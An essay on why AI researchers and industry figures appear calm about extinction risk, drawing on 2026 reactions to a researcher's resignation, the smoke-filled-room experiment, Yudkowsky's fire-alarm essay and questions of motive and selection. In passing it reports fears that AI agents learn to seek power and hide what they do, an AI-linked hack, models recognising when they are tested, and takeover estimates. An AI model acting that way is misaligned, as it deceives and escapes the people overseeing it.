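Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible. He also suspected that firms asking for a slowdown really wanted relief from legal liability, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. His estimate applies only to 2030, so a person could agree with it and still expect a catastrophe in 2040.

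Yann LeCun objected to the whole idea. Forlini reports that he called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and accused many people in AI safety of having an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism. He also denies that an intelligent machine would naturally want to dominate people, an urge he considers a product of human evolution, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. This argument does not depend on how soon superintelligence arrives. It does not fully answer Christiano, who fears that training itself could reward AI agents for seeking power and hiding what they do.

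Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported that Gary Marcus thought AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but saw no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. President Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "Hoax", and a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

LeCun, Huang and Marcus are calm because of what they believe, as were many of the researchers Gates interviewed. None of the three appears to be suppressing fear.

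### Private fear and public composure

Staff at the companies gave considerable support to Coxon's claim that people say more in private. After he resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", adding that it was "just public-facing now". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees, describes private meetings among staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after the Hugging Face hack in July. Many of them agreed that AI was being built too fast. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

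However, most of these statements describe beliefs, such as Hubinger's about what staff "earnestly believe", and fewer people described feelings. Drake Thomas of Anthropic promised a critic that he and his colleagues were simply scared, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC staff were "genuinely frightened".

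Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt locked in a race, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His testimony supports both explanations of expert calm. His own emotional reaction seems to have come late. He had been building these systems for three years when he decided to leave, a decision he described as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

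There are also signs of distress that was not meant for the public. In September the Financial Times reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, had taken sick leave for stress and were receiving counselling. An employee of Google DeepMind said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission, according to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박* (2026). Fear of extinction was only one cause. The institute's staff also faced tight testing schedules, and the DeepMind employee was troubled by military uses of AI. A former member of the institute said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic (quoted in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*).

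### The smoke-filled room

A 1968 experiment offers one explanation of why worried people might stay quiet. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 75% reported it. Ten others each sat with two confederates, who noticed the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working until the experimenters stopped the session after six minutes.

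Latané and Darley also tried groups of three ordinary students. If each student had behaved as he would have alone, the chance that at least one of them reported the smoke would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%). Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they thought it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas". Each had apparently seen that the others looked calm and concluded that nothing was wrong, while the others concluded the same from looking at him. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

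The experiment was small, and later research has found that bystanders hold each other back less when the danger is obvious. The experiment also fits the AI companies imperfectly, because the students did not know that the others were uneasy, whereas many AI staff knew from group chats what their colleagues thought. Pluralistic ignorance better explains calm outside the companies, among people who saw experts carrying on with their work and took this as a sign of safety.

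Fear of looking foolish is a more plausible explanation for the staff themselves. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet for a long time because they were very scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Amodei still expected mockery in late September, when he told an interviewer he would rather people made fun of him than discover that someone had used Claude to kill. Professional norms add to the pressure to keep quiet. Scientists win respect by being measured, and an employee who speaks about extinction is also speaking about his employer. Hinton said he left Google so he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected the company.

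### Whether September 2026 was a fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew on the smoke experiment in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes reacting socially acceptable, and less because it is evidence of fire. Smoke under a door may be better evidence, but a person who is the only one to run from it risks looking silly. Once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

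Yudkowsky thought that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no signal that would make it socially safe to show concern. People would always be able to argue about what the signs meant, because experts often cannot tell that a breakthrough is near even when they are working on it. Anyone waiting for an alarm would therefore still be waiting when AGI arrived. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that this overstates the importance of alarms, since people often act together on ambiguous evidence without one.

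September 2026 looks like a counterexample in some ways. Within days of Coxon's post, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears under their own names, and Leahy called it "a bit of a dam break". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Coxon thought his post spread because people had already seen that summer's cyberattacks. On that account, the hacking of Hugging Face was the warning sign, and Coxon was the first person to speak up publicly. In the about six weeks between the hack and his post, staff met and worried in private.

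But an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense has to settle the matter for everyone, and this one did not. LeCun attributed the incident to a badly designed container. Huang, Trump and the Pentagon official showed that a prominent person could still dismiss the danger without embarrassment, and most polls found little change in public opinion. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would argue in this way over what the warning signs meant.

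The events count against a strong version of his claim, that nothing will ever make it safe for experts to express fear, because it seems to have become safer inside the AI companies within a few days. The events don't contradict his narrower claim that no event will produce general agreement that the time to act has come. It also matters that the trigger was a colleague's resignation. An AI system had done something alarming in July, but people began to speak freely only when that colleague did.

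### Money and motives

Financial interest could make company staff exaggerate the danger or play it down. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and asking for investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also describes such warnings as advertisements for the technology's power. Investors were apparently untroubled, and *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the prospect of apocalypse "surprisingly bullish".

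The case that the warnings were not marketing is at least as strong. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if the warnings were marketing, they failed massively. According to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026), LeCun agrees that they were terrible marketing but fears that alarm will produce rules that protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. A warning can therefore hurt the industry as a whole but still help the firms that can afford to comply.

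An AI company may warn of danger to impress investors, or stay silent to avoid frightening them. Since self-interest can explain either choice, it is weak evidence of who is sincere. In a TechCrunch discussion summarised in Phoenix Technology's *AI公司频频警告人类末日* (2026), the editor Kirsten Korosec suggested that many researchers and executives may be truly worried, even though their warnings also benefit their companies commercially.

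What people give up is more informative than what they say. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, an odd admission from someone trying to make the strongest possible case. *Big Technology* points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, so his sacrifice may turn out smaller than it looked. Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but he could not act on this because nobody was offering the exchange.

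The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, and LeCun's new company is betting against large language models.

### Getting used to it, and getting on with it

Some experts may have lost some of their initial fear through habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they were being tested had once seemed like science fiction but had become a routine part of the work. Other staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Marks's remark about seniority is evidence against this, since habituation should make the longest-serving people the calmest. But people who helped to found a company because they feared AI may have been unusually worried from the start, and Marks was reporting an impression.

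Staying calm may also be a sensible way to work. When experienced testers quit or go on sick leave, fewer people remain to find dangerous behaviour before a model is released, so a calm tester may reduce the risk more than a frightened one. LeCun is harsher, saying that "paranoia" leads safety-minded staff to make poor decisions.

Christiano's manner in his 2026 Hinton Lectures doesn't show how afraid he is. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the talks, given over three evenings in Toronto, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He then went through the evidence, described how a takeover might happen and proposed remedies. His audience needed those proposals more than a display of fear.

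However, the smoke experiment suggests that an expert who stays calm in order to work well may unintentionally persuade other people that there is nothing to fear. The students in that experiment stayed in their seats because the confederates were calm.

### Who speaks

People who resign in protest, reply to a famous post or talk to a reporter are not a random sample of AI staff. Suppose companies employ 10,000 researchers and engineers, and 3% of them are terrified. Those 300 people could supply a month of news stories, and readers would reasonably conclude that the whole industry was terrified. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers, but people tend to choose peers who think as they do.

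Selection also works in the other direction. Someone with shares about to vest has a reason to keep quiet, and someone too distressed to work may not want to talk about it. The most frightened researchers may have left the field years ago or never joined it. According to the Financial Times, the three leading American companies have lost more than 12 senior researchers over safety concerns in two years. Each departure leaves the remaining staff a little calmer on average, even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

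This problem affects Gates's interviews less, because Gates approached the researchers rather than waiting for them to come forward. But the interviews took place before ChatGPT, and the questions were mainly about arguments. Since September, nobody has published similar interviews with company staff who did not sign anything, asking how often they feel afraid.
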